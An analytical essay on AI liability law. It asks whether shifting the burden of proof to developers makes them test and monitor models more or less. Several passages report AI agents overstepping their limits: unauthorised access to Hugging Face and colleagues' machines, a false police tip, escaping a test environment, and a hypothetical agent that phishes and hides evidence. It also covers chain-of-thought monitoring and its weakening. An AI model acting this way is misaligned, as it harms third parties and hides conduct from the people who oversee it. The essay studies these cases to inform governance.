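# Do burden-shifting liability rules encourage AI developers to look for model failures?

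## What burden-shifting rules are and how developers learn of model failures

A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove the case. Under a burden-shifting liability rule, the developer of an AI system instead has to prove some disputed point, such as that it took proper care or that its system did not cause the harm, and loses on that point if the evidence falls short. The usual reason for such a rule is that the developer holds most of the evidence. The rule may also change how hard developers search for dangerous behaviour in their own models, and there are serious arguments both that it makes them search more and that it makes them search less.

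A company that builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, can pay for a second system that monitors them. OpenAI has one for the agents it runs internally. To test a new version, it replayed a small set of sessions in which a model had done things its operators did not want. The new version caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one of those cases, the model noticed that a resource had gone missing, logged in to other live machines under its owner's name, and tried and failed to log in to machines belonging to other employees.

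Suppose the company sells the agent, and a customer's copy does something similar to a stranger's servers, destroying the stranger's data. The stranger's lawyer will ask for the monitoring records and may read that entry out in court as proof that the company knew what its agent was likely to do. A company that never paid for the monitor would have no such entry.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents of this general kind that have already happened: OpenAI's internal agents spent days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department; and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked multiple companies. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face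 incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. *Looking* for dangerous behaviour includes testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, and both produce the sort of documents the attorneys general want kept.

### What an injured person has to prove

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff suing for negligence in an American court must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. A plaintiff suing the seller of a defective product must prove a defect instead of a breach.

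*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives a useful example for applying these rules. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides the evidence, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice the theft. A victim then sues the developer.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company has a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. This duty can be hard to establish because courts read "foreseeably" broadly in some cases and narrowly in others. What a developer could foresee also depends a good deal on what its tests found, and the victim has not seen those tests. OpenAI is now contesting foreseeability in a Florida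 federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

To prove breach, the victim has to identify something the developer should have done but didn't. Weil reads current Rhode Island law as requiring proof of a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and thinks such proof may be impossible to find. The victim has only some emails, while the company's files show which filters it tried, which warnings its staff raised and what the last round of tests found.

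A victim who claims that a product was defective faces the same problem. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product liability law that covers software and applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. (In the United States, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common answer in 2024 was that it did not, unless it came inside a physical object.) One phishing spree is weak evidence of how safe an agent is in general. The developer can check how often the agent sends phishing messages across all its sessions, but the victim cannot.

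Causation may be the hardest of the four to prove. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. A victim who does know must still show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's failing. The direct way to check is to run the same model again with the missing safeguard in place. That requires the logs of the original session and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and which developers guard closely. The user, the firm that customised the agent and the firm that hosted it can also blame one another.

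Damage is the element for which the injured person usually has better evidence than the developer, such as bank statements or medical bills. But American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, and the developer's logs may be the only full list of the accounts that the agent opened in the victim's name.

Some claims may still succeed despite these obstacles. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. A court has less evidence for such an inference when an AI agent hides what it did.

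### Liability standards, proof and knowledge

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) defines strict liability as a rule under which whoever causes an accident pays for the harm. The phishing agent's developer would owe the victim compensation even if it had spent a year carefully testing the agent. Under negligence, the developer pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. It would probably have to pay if it skipped a fraud test that all its competitors ran, but probably not if it ran the test and acted on the result.

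Shavell notes that a court needs to observe only the harm under strict liability, but must also observe the defendant's care under negligence. AI developers keep the evidence of their care in-house. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that current law is unlikely to make AI companies strictly liable, at least if courts see AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

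The burden of proof decides who loses an issue when the evidence doesn't settle it. The victim normally bears this burden, so if nobody can show whether the developer ever tested its agent for fraud, the victim loses on breach. Under a burden-shifting rule, the developer would lose on the same evidence. This is milder than strict liability because a developer can still win by proving it took reasonable care.

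Lawmakers often shift the burden with a presumption, which FindLaw's *Presumption* defines as an inference that the law requires a court to draw once someone has proved some other fact. A presumption is rebuttable, as Justia's *rebuttable presumption* defines the term, if the party it works against may disprove the inference with evidence. For instance, a statute might provide that once the victim shows that the agent sent the phishing emails, the court presumes the agent is defective until the developer proves otherwise. The European directive leaves the burden with the injured person by default and presumes a defect or a causal link only in listed situations, such as when a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

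Disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, is the duty to hand relevant evidence to the other side. Under the directive, an injured person who has shown that their claim is plausible can obtain evidence that is necessary and proportionate, so the phishing victim could ask for the logs of the agent's session. Disclosure can involve a lot of data. In January 2026 a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps, in a copyright case (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the party holding the evidence. In July 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the New York Times and other publishers in that case had asked a judge to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted conversation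 logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its data for their content.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to a party because a reasonable party would have had it. Contract lawyers use the same idea, which Winston & Strawn's *Defining Knowledge in a Purchase Agreement* describes as an objective test of what a reasonable person should have known. If a developer's support inbox holds three hundred complaints about phishing by its AI agent, a court may treat the developer as knowing about the phishing even if no one there had read them.

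### How developers look, and what they keep

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), a study published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the search for model failures into three stages. Developers audit models before deployment, monitor them in operation and investigate incidents afterwards.

The audits rest largely on capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure whether a model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, describes comparing the scores with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. The results go into a model report,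 and the company publishes details in a system card when the model launches. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This is good engineering practice, but a lawyer for an injured client would read that record as the developer's own list of the ways it expected to be wrong.

In red-teaming, people attack a model, for example by coaxing it into helping with a fraud. OpenAI uses expert red-teamers to check what its evaluations seem to show. A successful attack usually leaves a transcript with the prompt and the harmful answer.

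Monitoring a model's use produces far more records. Automated detectors scan the model's activity and staff review what the detectors flag, which leaves sessions, alerts and decisions on file. For some alerts, OpenAI halts the process if its safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Records kept under that rule can show both the alert and what someone decided to do about it.

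Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor that reads this text and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The text is useful because it may include things that training has discouraged the model from saying in its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. This also makes it a legal risk for developers to store, because a passage in which an agent works out how to steal identities would seem to a jury much like a confession. However, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring relies on, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

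Sometimes an outsider finds the failure first. OpenAI's framework lists users, regulators and the press among those who may report an incident. A response team then works out the root cause, scope and impact, may write a retrospective, and reports to the authorities where the law requires it. A root-cause analysis comes close to proving causation for an injured person who otherwise could not.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), AI systems' work is easier to audit than the same work by humans because the systems leave so many logs, reasoning texts and internal measurements. Developers accumulate some of these records even when they aren't looking for danger. For example, OpenAI kept its chat logs in the ordinary course of business, and Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* notes that this made the copyright dispute over them possible. But developers produce red-team transcripts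 and root-cause analyses only when they decide to look for failures, and a developer worried about lawsuits can choose not to look.

### Two opposed predictions

On one view, shifting the burden of proof leads developers to gather evidence of care. If a developer loses whenever the court cannot tell whether it was careful enough, it has a reason to test and monitor its models and keep the results. This extends a familiar argument about liability in general. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer that takes precautions causes fewer injuries and is less likely to be found negligent when one occurs. Weil expects strict liability to push companies into testing and red-teaming, because they are best placed to identify which measures work. Calo thinks that even ordinary negligence law can lead to stronger testing, much as it has in computer security.

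The opposing view is that burden-shifting makes it riskier for developers to have findings on record. Van der Merwe and colleagues also raise this worry, but about ordinary negligence, where the injured person bears the burden of proof. They suggest that fear of liability could discourage companies from adequately investigating or documenting risks, because the record might later help an injured person establish negligence. For example, a fraud test might reveal a problem that the developer cannot fully fix before launch. The developer must then either delay the launch or release the model with a written record of a known hazard, a choice it could avoid by skipping the test. Whether the worry still applies when the burden shifts to the developer requires further argument.

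The outcome depends largely on what records the developer has when the case comes to court. The table shows which side is likely to lose on whether the developer took enough care.

| What the file holds | Injured person bears the burden | Developer bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the behaviour | Injured person | Developer |
| Thorough tests, and a fix for what they found | Injured person | Injured person |
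| A dangerous finding that the developer left alone | Developer | Developer |

When the injured person bears the burden of proof, as is usual, a developer that does not look for failures wins, and looking can only leave its position unchanged or make it worse. This assumes that the court does not treat the failure to test as careless in itself, which some courts would do if the injured person could find out that nobody had tested. When the developer bears the burden, it loses if it does not look, and it can win only by looking and then fixing what it finds. On these simple assumptions, the first prediction is right.

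The assumptions can fail in two ways. First, a developer with no findings on file may not lose. If the injured person cannot establish the trigger without the developer's own findings, the burden never shifts, and if the law accepts the defense that nobody could have discovered the danger, having found nothing may even help the developer. Second, a record of a dangerous failure may expose the developer to more liability than having no record. A developer that cannot prove it took care owes compensation to the person it injured, but one that knew of the danger and went ahead may also owe punitive damages, which American courts reserve for particularly egregious conduct. The next claimant and the regulator can also use the same record.

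## Finding the fact that shifts the burden

The trigger of a burden-shifting rule is the fact that must be in evidence before the burden moves. A developer that wants to keep the burden on the other side can try to prevent that fact from arising or prevent anyone from proving it. Whether the rule makes developers look harder for failures depends on what they must do to avoid the trigger.

Lawmakers can choose among four main kinds of trigger. The burden may shift because the developer failed to test or monitor its model, because it knew about the failure, because it broke a safety rule or withheld evidence, or because the model malfunctioned or the case is unusually hard to prove. Some laws combine several triggers.

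### Failing to look

In June 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs, California. Nobody saw it happen. A guest had watched them playing on rubber rafts, and more than half an hour later he found their bodies at the deep end. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying that there was none, and the motel had done neither. The motel denied that this had caused the deaths, and a jury found in its favour.

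The Supreme Court of California reversed that result in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A lifeguard's main job is to rescue people, but an attentive one also sees how accidents happen. By not providing one, the motel had deprived the father and son of protection and their family of a witness. If the family still had to prove exactly how the two had drowned, the motel would benefit from a gap in the evidence that it had created. The court therefore shifted the burden on causation, so that at a new trial the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

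Before the burden moved, the family had to show that the motel was negligent in not providing a lifeguard and that the known facts strongly suggested a competent one would have prevented the deaths. The judges compared the case with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired at the same moment and a pellet hit a third man, who could not tell whose it was. The court had made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. The judges thought the case against the motel was stronger in one respect, because anyone could foresee that a pool without a lifeguard would have no witness, while the hunters' carelessness had made the shot untraceable only by coincidence.

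A developer that releases an AI agent without monitoring it is in much the same position as the motel in *Haft*. Suppose the agent wipes a stranger's home server, and the developer kept no record of the session. If a court followed *Haft*, the developer would have to prove that a monitor would not have prevented the damage, which is hard to do without that record. The obvious way to keep the burden from shifting is to run a monitor, so this rule gives developers a direct reason to look for failures.

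However, the trigger only works if the law already requires developers to look for failures. California's statute specified that a lifeguard had to hold a Red Cross or YMCA senior certificate, or equivalent qualifications, and could have no other duties while people were swimming. If the law merely told AI developers to monitor their agents, a company might comply with a cheap monitor that caught very little. The trigger is also harder to prove with software. Any guest at the pool could see there was no lifeguard, but a victim would usually need disclosure to find out whether a developer had a monitor.

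Because the motel charged no direct fee for the pool, it could have met its duty by posting a warning sign instead of providing a lifeguard. The motel argued that the court should consider only the harm caused by the missing sign, and that there was none because the Hafts could see that no lifeguard was on duty. The court refused and held the motel responsible for the missing lifeguard because it had provided neither. But a motel with a proper sign would have complied without watching anyone. Similarly, if a statute let AI developers comply by publishing a notice that they do not monitor their agents, many might do that instead of monitoring them.

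### Knowing about the failure

A legislature could instead shift the burden once the injured person proves that the developer knew about the failure. Under this rule, a developer can keep the burden from shifting by not finding out about failures. The rule does seem fair when a company knew its agent sent phishing emails and sold it anyway, because that company has little claim to the benefit of the doubt.

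Suppose two companies have similar agents. One tests for fraud, finds that its agent sends phishing emails in two sessions out of a hundred, reduces this to one in a thousand and releases it. The other releases its agent without testing. Both agents then steal from someone. A rule like this makes it legally safer for a company not to test. The first company has to prove its case because its own test established the fact that shifts the burden, while the second company's victim still has to prove everything.

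Including constructive knowledge would help a little, but the injured person would have to prove what reasonable testing would have found, and the rule shifts the burden because such things are hard to prove.

*Haft* offers a better way to use evidence of what a defendant knew. Before the drownings, a county health inspector had visited the motel and reported that required safety equipment was missing. The trial judge told the jury to disregard two of the inspector's reports. The Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have considered them, but only in deciding whether the motel's misconduct was wilful. The reports were not crucial to negligence because ignorance of the safety regulations would have been no excuse, so the family could establish the basic claim without showing what the motel knew. A statute could treat AI developers the same way, although a developer would still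 have some reason to fear a record that made its conduct look wilful.

### Breaking a rule or withholding evidence

The European Union's revised product liability directive contains several presumptions, each with its own trigger. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, such as family photographs that an AI agent deleted. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used professionally and purely financial loss, so a person whose money an AI agent stole would have to rely on other law.

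If the owner of the photographs obtains a disclosure order under Article 9 and the developer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective. According to the European Union's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a defendant may even have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. So a developer might have to search its logs and list the other times the agent deleted files, instead of handing over millions of raw records.

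A developer avoids this presumption by disclosing the evidence it has, and Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a company never tested whether its agent deletes files without permission, it can truthfully say it has no results to disclose. This trigger therefore discourages developers from hiding their findings but gives them no reason to look for failures. A developer that expects to have to hand over its files may even prefer to keep few records, unless another law requires it to keep them.

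Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect if the injured person shows that the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals give the example of a product that cannot log its own operation when the law requires it to. The missing record can then itself shift the burden, much as the missing lifeguard did in California.

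How much this encourages developers to look for failures depends on what safety law requires. A legislature could strengthen the incentive by adding duties to test and monitor, but breaching them may not trigger the presumption in Article 10, which refers to a *product* that does not comply. An agent without a required logging function is clearly such a product. If an agent has every required function but its developer skipped a required test, a court might decide that the product itself complies.

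### Malfunctions and cases that are hard to prove

A court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The European Union's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Some failures of AI agents may be as obvious, such as when an agent asked to rename one file deletes a photo archive. Others will be disputed. If the user told the agent to "clear up some space", the developer can argue that the agent did what it was told.

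Two further presumptions help with these harder cases. If a product is shown to be defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. And if the injured person faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes whichever is too hard to prove, provided the injured person shows that it is likely. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so requiring only likelihood lowers the standard considerably. The injured person does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make the case difficult.

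Courts may find such difficulty quite often. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots used in education. It assumes that the defendant cooperates fully and hands over its documentation, training data and logs, yet concludes that an expert would still have trouble proving fault or a defect. The systems learn statistical patterns instead of causes, their workings are opaque, and they can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those they trained on. Some also keep learning after release, so the system an expert examines may differ from the one that caused the accident.

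The malfunction trigger gives developers a good reason to look for faults. The owner of the photographs can show that they are gone without using the developer's test results, so having no results doesn't protect the developer. Its best protection is to find the fault and fix it before release.

The effect of the difficulty trigger is less clear. Good logs make a case easier to prove, which may keep the burden on the injured person, but they may also prove that person's case. Without logs, the injured person has a stronger argument that proof is excessively difficult, but may have less evidence that a defect was likely. Developers with poor records will usually face the presumption if courts infer a likely defect from the accident alone, but may avoid it if courts want evidence from other sessions.

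### Rebuttal, and defects that nobody could discover

A developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also dispute that the case is excessively difficult. To rebut a presumption, the developer has to prove that the agent was not defective or that the defect did not cause the damage. Proof of careful testing is not enough, because liability under the directive does not depend on fault. But testing and monitoring can still produce the evidence the developer needs. For instance, a session log might show that the user had confirmed the deletion or that another company's program had made it.

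The directive also gives some protection to a developer that finds a fault and acts on it. An updated version does not by itself show that the previous version was defective. A recall does not create a presumption of a defect either, although a court may take it into account.

A developer that cannot rebut the presumption may still have a defence. Under Article 11, it is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The European Union's recitals explain that the test is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not what the particular company knew.

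A developer that never tested its agent therefore cannot use its ignorance of a fault as a defence. If a published method would have revealed that the agent tended to delete files, the defence fails, even if nobody at the company had read about the method. The defence can succeed for a company that never looked for the fault, provided no accessible method would have found it, but the company would have to prove this in court without any test results of its own.

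The defence may work less well where a few companies do most of the relevant research. Courts may expect a developer that invents a better test to catch more failures, a risk it could avoid by relying on published tests. This risk depends largely on what "accessible" means. If a laboratory keeps a new test secret, its competitors can argue that the knowledge was not accessible to them, but the laboratory would have trouble arguing the same. The defence therefore encourages developers to use existing tests but may slightly discourage them from inventing new ones.

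It also gives them a reason to keep looking after release. Under the recitals, the relevant state of knowledge covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. A company that hosts its own model and can change it at any time may therefore lose the defence because of a test that someone publishes a year after launch. The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour, so a developer could not easily escape liability by pointing out that AI agents are unpredictable.

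Some countries might not allow the defence. Article 18 lets governments keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for specific product categories if the public interest justifies it.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Baird (2026) reports that by September, three of the 27 had finished and twelve more had draft legislation. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Germany, Finland and Lithuania among the countries that had published drafts by June. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This could matter a good deal for AI models, which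 developers often revise.

In principle, national laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this. But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that draft national laws already differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects and on how much evidence a defendant must disclose. Both differences affect what a developer gains by looking for failures, so the incentive to look may vary by country.

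### The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposal to help people who sue over AI under national fault-based laws. It was not limited to the types of damage listed in the product liability directive, so it could also have helped people claim for other losses that national law compensates.

Its central provision, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, was a presumption of causation. Suppose an automated screening system wrongly rejected a job applicant. She would have to show that the defendant breached a legal duty directly intended to protect against the damage she suffered, and that the system's output gave rise to that damage. The court would also have to consider it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. It would then presume a causal link between the two, which the defendant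 could try to disprove. So if the company had trained the system on data that failed the legal quality standards, the applicant would not have to trace her rejection to particular faults in the data.

If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court would presume that it had breached the duty the evidence was meant to prove. Unlike the product liability directive's presumption, this one expressly covered a failure to preserve evidence, but both applied only to evidence that the defendant had.

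For AI systems legally classed as high-risk, the proposal tied the relevant breaches to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. It treated the companies that supply these systems, which the Act calls providers, differently from the organisations that use them. A user could trigger the presumption by failing to monitor the system in line with its instructions or to suspend it when appropriate. For example, a hospital that ignored a diagnostic system's warnings could face the presumption, and could avoid it by assigning someone to watch the system and stop it when necessary.

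The presumption had different triggers for providers: poor training data, inadequate transparency, a design that prevented effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, and failure to take necessary corrective action immediately. Failing to monitor the system after release was not one of them, although the court would take the provider's risk management into account. The proposal thus put more direct pressure to monitor on the hospital than on the company that built the system, even though the company would usually be better placed to notice a fault appearing in many hospitals at once. The duty to take corrective action might have partly made up for this, but a provider would have less to correct if it found no faults.

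The proposal, however, rewarded good records in a way that the product liability directive does not make explicit. The presumption would not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the injured person could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. A provider with logs that an outside expert could follow might therefore keep the burden of proof on the injured person. For other systems, the presumption would apply only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

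A revised draft, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), reflected the final text of the AI Act. But the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. It withdrew the proposal later that year, so nobody can observe how developers would have responded.

### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

American courts could shift the burden without a statute. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale and co-wrote the earlier study of tort law and AI with van der Merwe and others.

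The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened. Many states have a similar doctrine for products that clearly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to AI models that behave in a clearly flawed way. One possible definition of clearly flawed behaviour is anything that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as stealing identities. Another is behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet either definition.

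The doctrine has two versions, which create different incentives. In the weaker version, the malfunction is enough evidence of breach to get the case to a jury, which may find the developer negligent but does not have to. Only the stronger version fully shifts the burden of proof, requiring the jury to find for the injured person unless the developer proves that it probably was not negligent. A developer with no testing records would lose under the stronger version but might still win under the weaker one. Ramakrishnan discusses both and recommends the weaker version.

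The main argument for the proposal is that a serious malfunction is good evidence of negligence. Either the developer failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a significant risk, or it knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Both count against the developer, so remaining ignorant of the risk does not help it.

Ramakrishnan also argues that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the independent organisations that test models, and make up most of their staff. Some probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to the models. Even a plaintiff who obtains all the relevant documents may have trouble finding someone qualified and willing to explain them to a jury.

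Strict liability would solve these problems too, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would give developers too little reason to prevent disasters they could not afford to pay for. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes, and a disaster would cause $200 billion of damage. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer can expect to pay, which cannot exceed its assets. The last column assumes a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

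| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer does best with the basic programme under strict liability, but with the advanced one under negligence, because proving reasonable care then frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan believes negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but these figures do not support that if damages are the only concern. If only the comprehensive programme counted as reasonable care in court, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Still, the example gives a reason to let developers escape liability by proving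 care, as they could under either version of the malfunction doctrine.

The doctrine also has a drawback, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges. If a malfunction is enough to win, lawyers may not investigate which tests the developer skipped. An injured person who has to prove negligence has a strong reason to investigate what the developer did, and the findings can inform the public and regulators. He cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls in this way, and studies suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court.

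Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make someone with a probably valid claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people. He also expects lawyers to keep investigating, because evidence of serious misconduct can increase the damages. He cites the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to. Raine's family accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health.

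The point about damages is reasonable, but we can't learn much about the proposed doctrine from the Raine case. The family sued under existing law, so its lawyers had reason to look for evidence of negligence whether or not they hoped for extra damages. OpenAI's response is more informative, because the company relied on its testing record to defend itself. A developer that had to prove it took care would need such a record even more.

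A developer might also try to avoid the trigger by making it hard to prove that its model was involved. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it publishes them and criminals use the model for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model was used. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can log how people use it, and the logs may show that its model was the source. Strict liability therefore favours publishing the weights, even though that is riskier. Negligence gives the company a reason not to publish, since a court may find that publishing without good reason was itself careless. But the victims could make that argument only if they first showed that the company's model had harmed them.

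## Checking whether the liability standard excuses ignorance

When a developer has to prove it took reasonable care, the court could judge that care by what the developer actually knew, what it should have known, or what everyone learned after the accident. If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that never tested its model may have an easy defence.

The basic economic theory of accidents does not settle which of these is best. In Shavell's survey of that theory, an injurer spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses that level. Under negligence the court sets the standard at the same level, and the injurer meets it to avoid paying for the harm. But Polinsky (1987) points out in *Optimal Liability When the Injurer's Information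 About the Victim's Loss is Imperfect* that the injurer must know the size of the loss before it acts. A developer about to release a new AI agent often does not know how large the loss would be.

### Paying to find out

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) extended the theory to include an injurer that does not know whether its activity is dangerous and can pay a fixed cost to find out before choosing how much care to take.

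Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its new agent is dangerous. A dangerous agent causes $100 million of harm on average, and a safe one causes none. A safeguard costs $30 million and reduces the harm from a dangerous agent to $20 million. A $5 million test shows for certain whether the agent is dangerous.

Without the test, the safeguard is not worth buying, because it costs $30 million and prevents only $20 million of harm on average (a quarter of $80 million). The developer therefore releases the agent unprotected, at an average cost to society of $25 million. The test lets the developer buy the safeguard only when the agent needs it. The safeguard and the remaining harm then cost an average of $12.5 million, and adding the cost of the test brings the total to $17.5 million. So the developer ought to test, and under strict liability it will, because it bears all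 of these costs.

*Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) summarises which versions of negligence Shavell found to work. Under *complete negligence*, a developer is liable if it failed to run a test worth running or if it took too little care. A developer that tests, and buys the safeguard when necessary, pays $12.5 million on average, and its victims bear the remaining harm. A developer that does not test pays $25 million in damages, so testing is cheaper.

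Under an *optimal knowledge* rule, the court asks how much care would have been right for a developer that had learned everything worth learning. Here, that means putting the safeguard on a dangerous agent. The rule does not penalise a missing test directly, but without testing, a developer could be sure of meeting the standard only by spending $30 million on the safeguard every time, so it tests. This is close to judging developers by constructive knowledge.

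Under an *actual knowledge* rule, the court considers only what the developer knew. A developer that has not tested knows only that there is a one-in-four chance of danger, and at those odds the safeguard is not worth buying. It is therefore not negligent and pays nothing, whereas testing would have cost it $12.5 million. Its victims bear $25 million of harm.

Finally, the court could judge care by the *true state* of the world, asking what care would have been right for the agent as it really was, even if finding out was not worth the expense. This works when the test costs $5 million. If the test costs $15 million, society is better off without it, because the total cost is $27.5 million with the test and $25 million without. But the developer would test anyway, because it would pay $22.5 million with the test and $25 million without.

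A good rule therefore makes the developer run the $5 million test and skip the $15 million one.

| Rule | Developer pays with $5m test | Developer pays without it | Runs $5m test? | Runs $15m test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $17.5m | $25m | Yes | No |
| Complete negligence | $12.5m | $25m | Yes | No |
| Optimal knowledge | $12.5m | $25m | Yes | No |
| Actual knowledge | $12.5m | Nothing | No | No |
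| True state | $12.5m | $25m | Yes | Yes |

An actual knowledge rule does not always discourage testing. If the chance of danger were one in two, the safeguard would be worth buying even without a test, and a court would expect every untested developer to spend $30 million on it. Testing would cost $20 million on average, including the safeguard when necessary, so the developer would test to save money. More generally, Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) show in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that, leaving aside the cost of the test and risk aversion, learning about the risk leaves injurers worse off under this rule when informed injurers spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones. A legislature that wants to keep an actual knowledge standard could therefore encourage testing by requiring a lot of care from anyone who has not tested.

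### Excessive testing and hindsight

The $15 million test illustrates a problem that Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, found with legal advice. When advice tells people what they will properly be liable for, they buy the right amount of it under strict liability but too much under negligence, because someone who learns the standard and meets it no longer pays for the remaining harm. The test's information is worth $12.5 million to society but $17.5 million to the developer. The $5 million difference is the harm that a dangerous agent still causes with the safeguard, which the victims now bear.

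Kaplow and Shavell also found that, under both rules, people buy too much advice about mistakes that courts are likely to make. A developer might, for instance, pay to find out which benchmarks impress judges, which would not make its model safer. Too much real testing is probably less of a worry for AI than these economic models suggest, because they leave out how one company's results can help other companies and regulators.

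Negligence can also lead developers to release too many products, because they pay for care but not for the harm that remains. If an agent were worth $15 million to the developer in the example but cost society $17.5 million in total, the developer would release it under complete negligence but not under strict liability.

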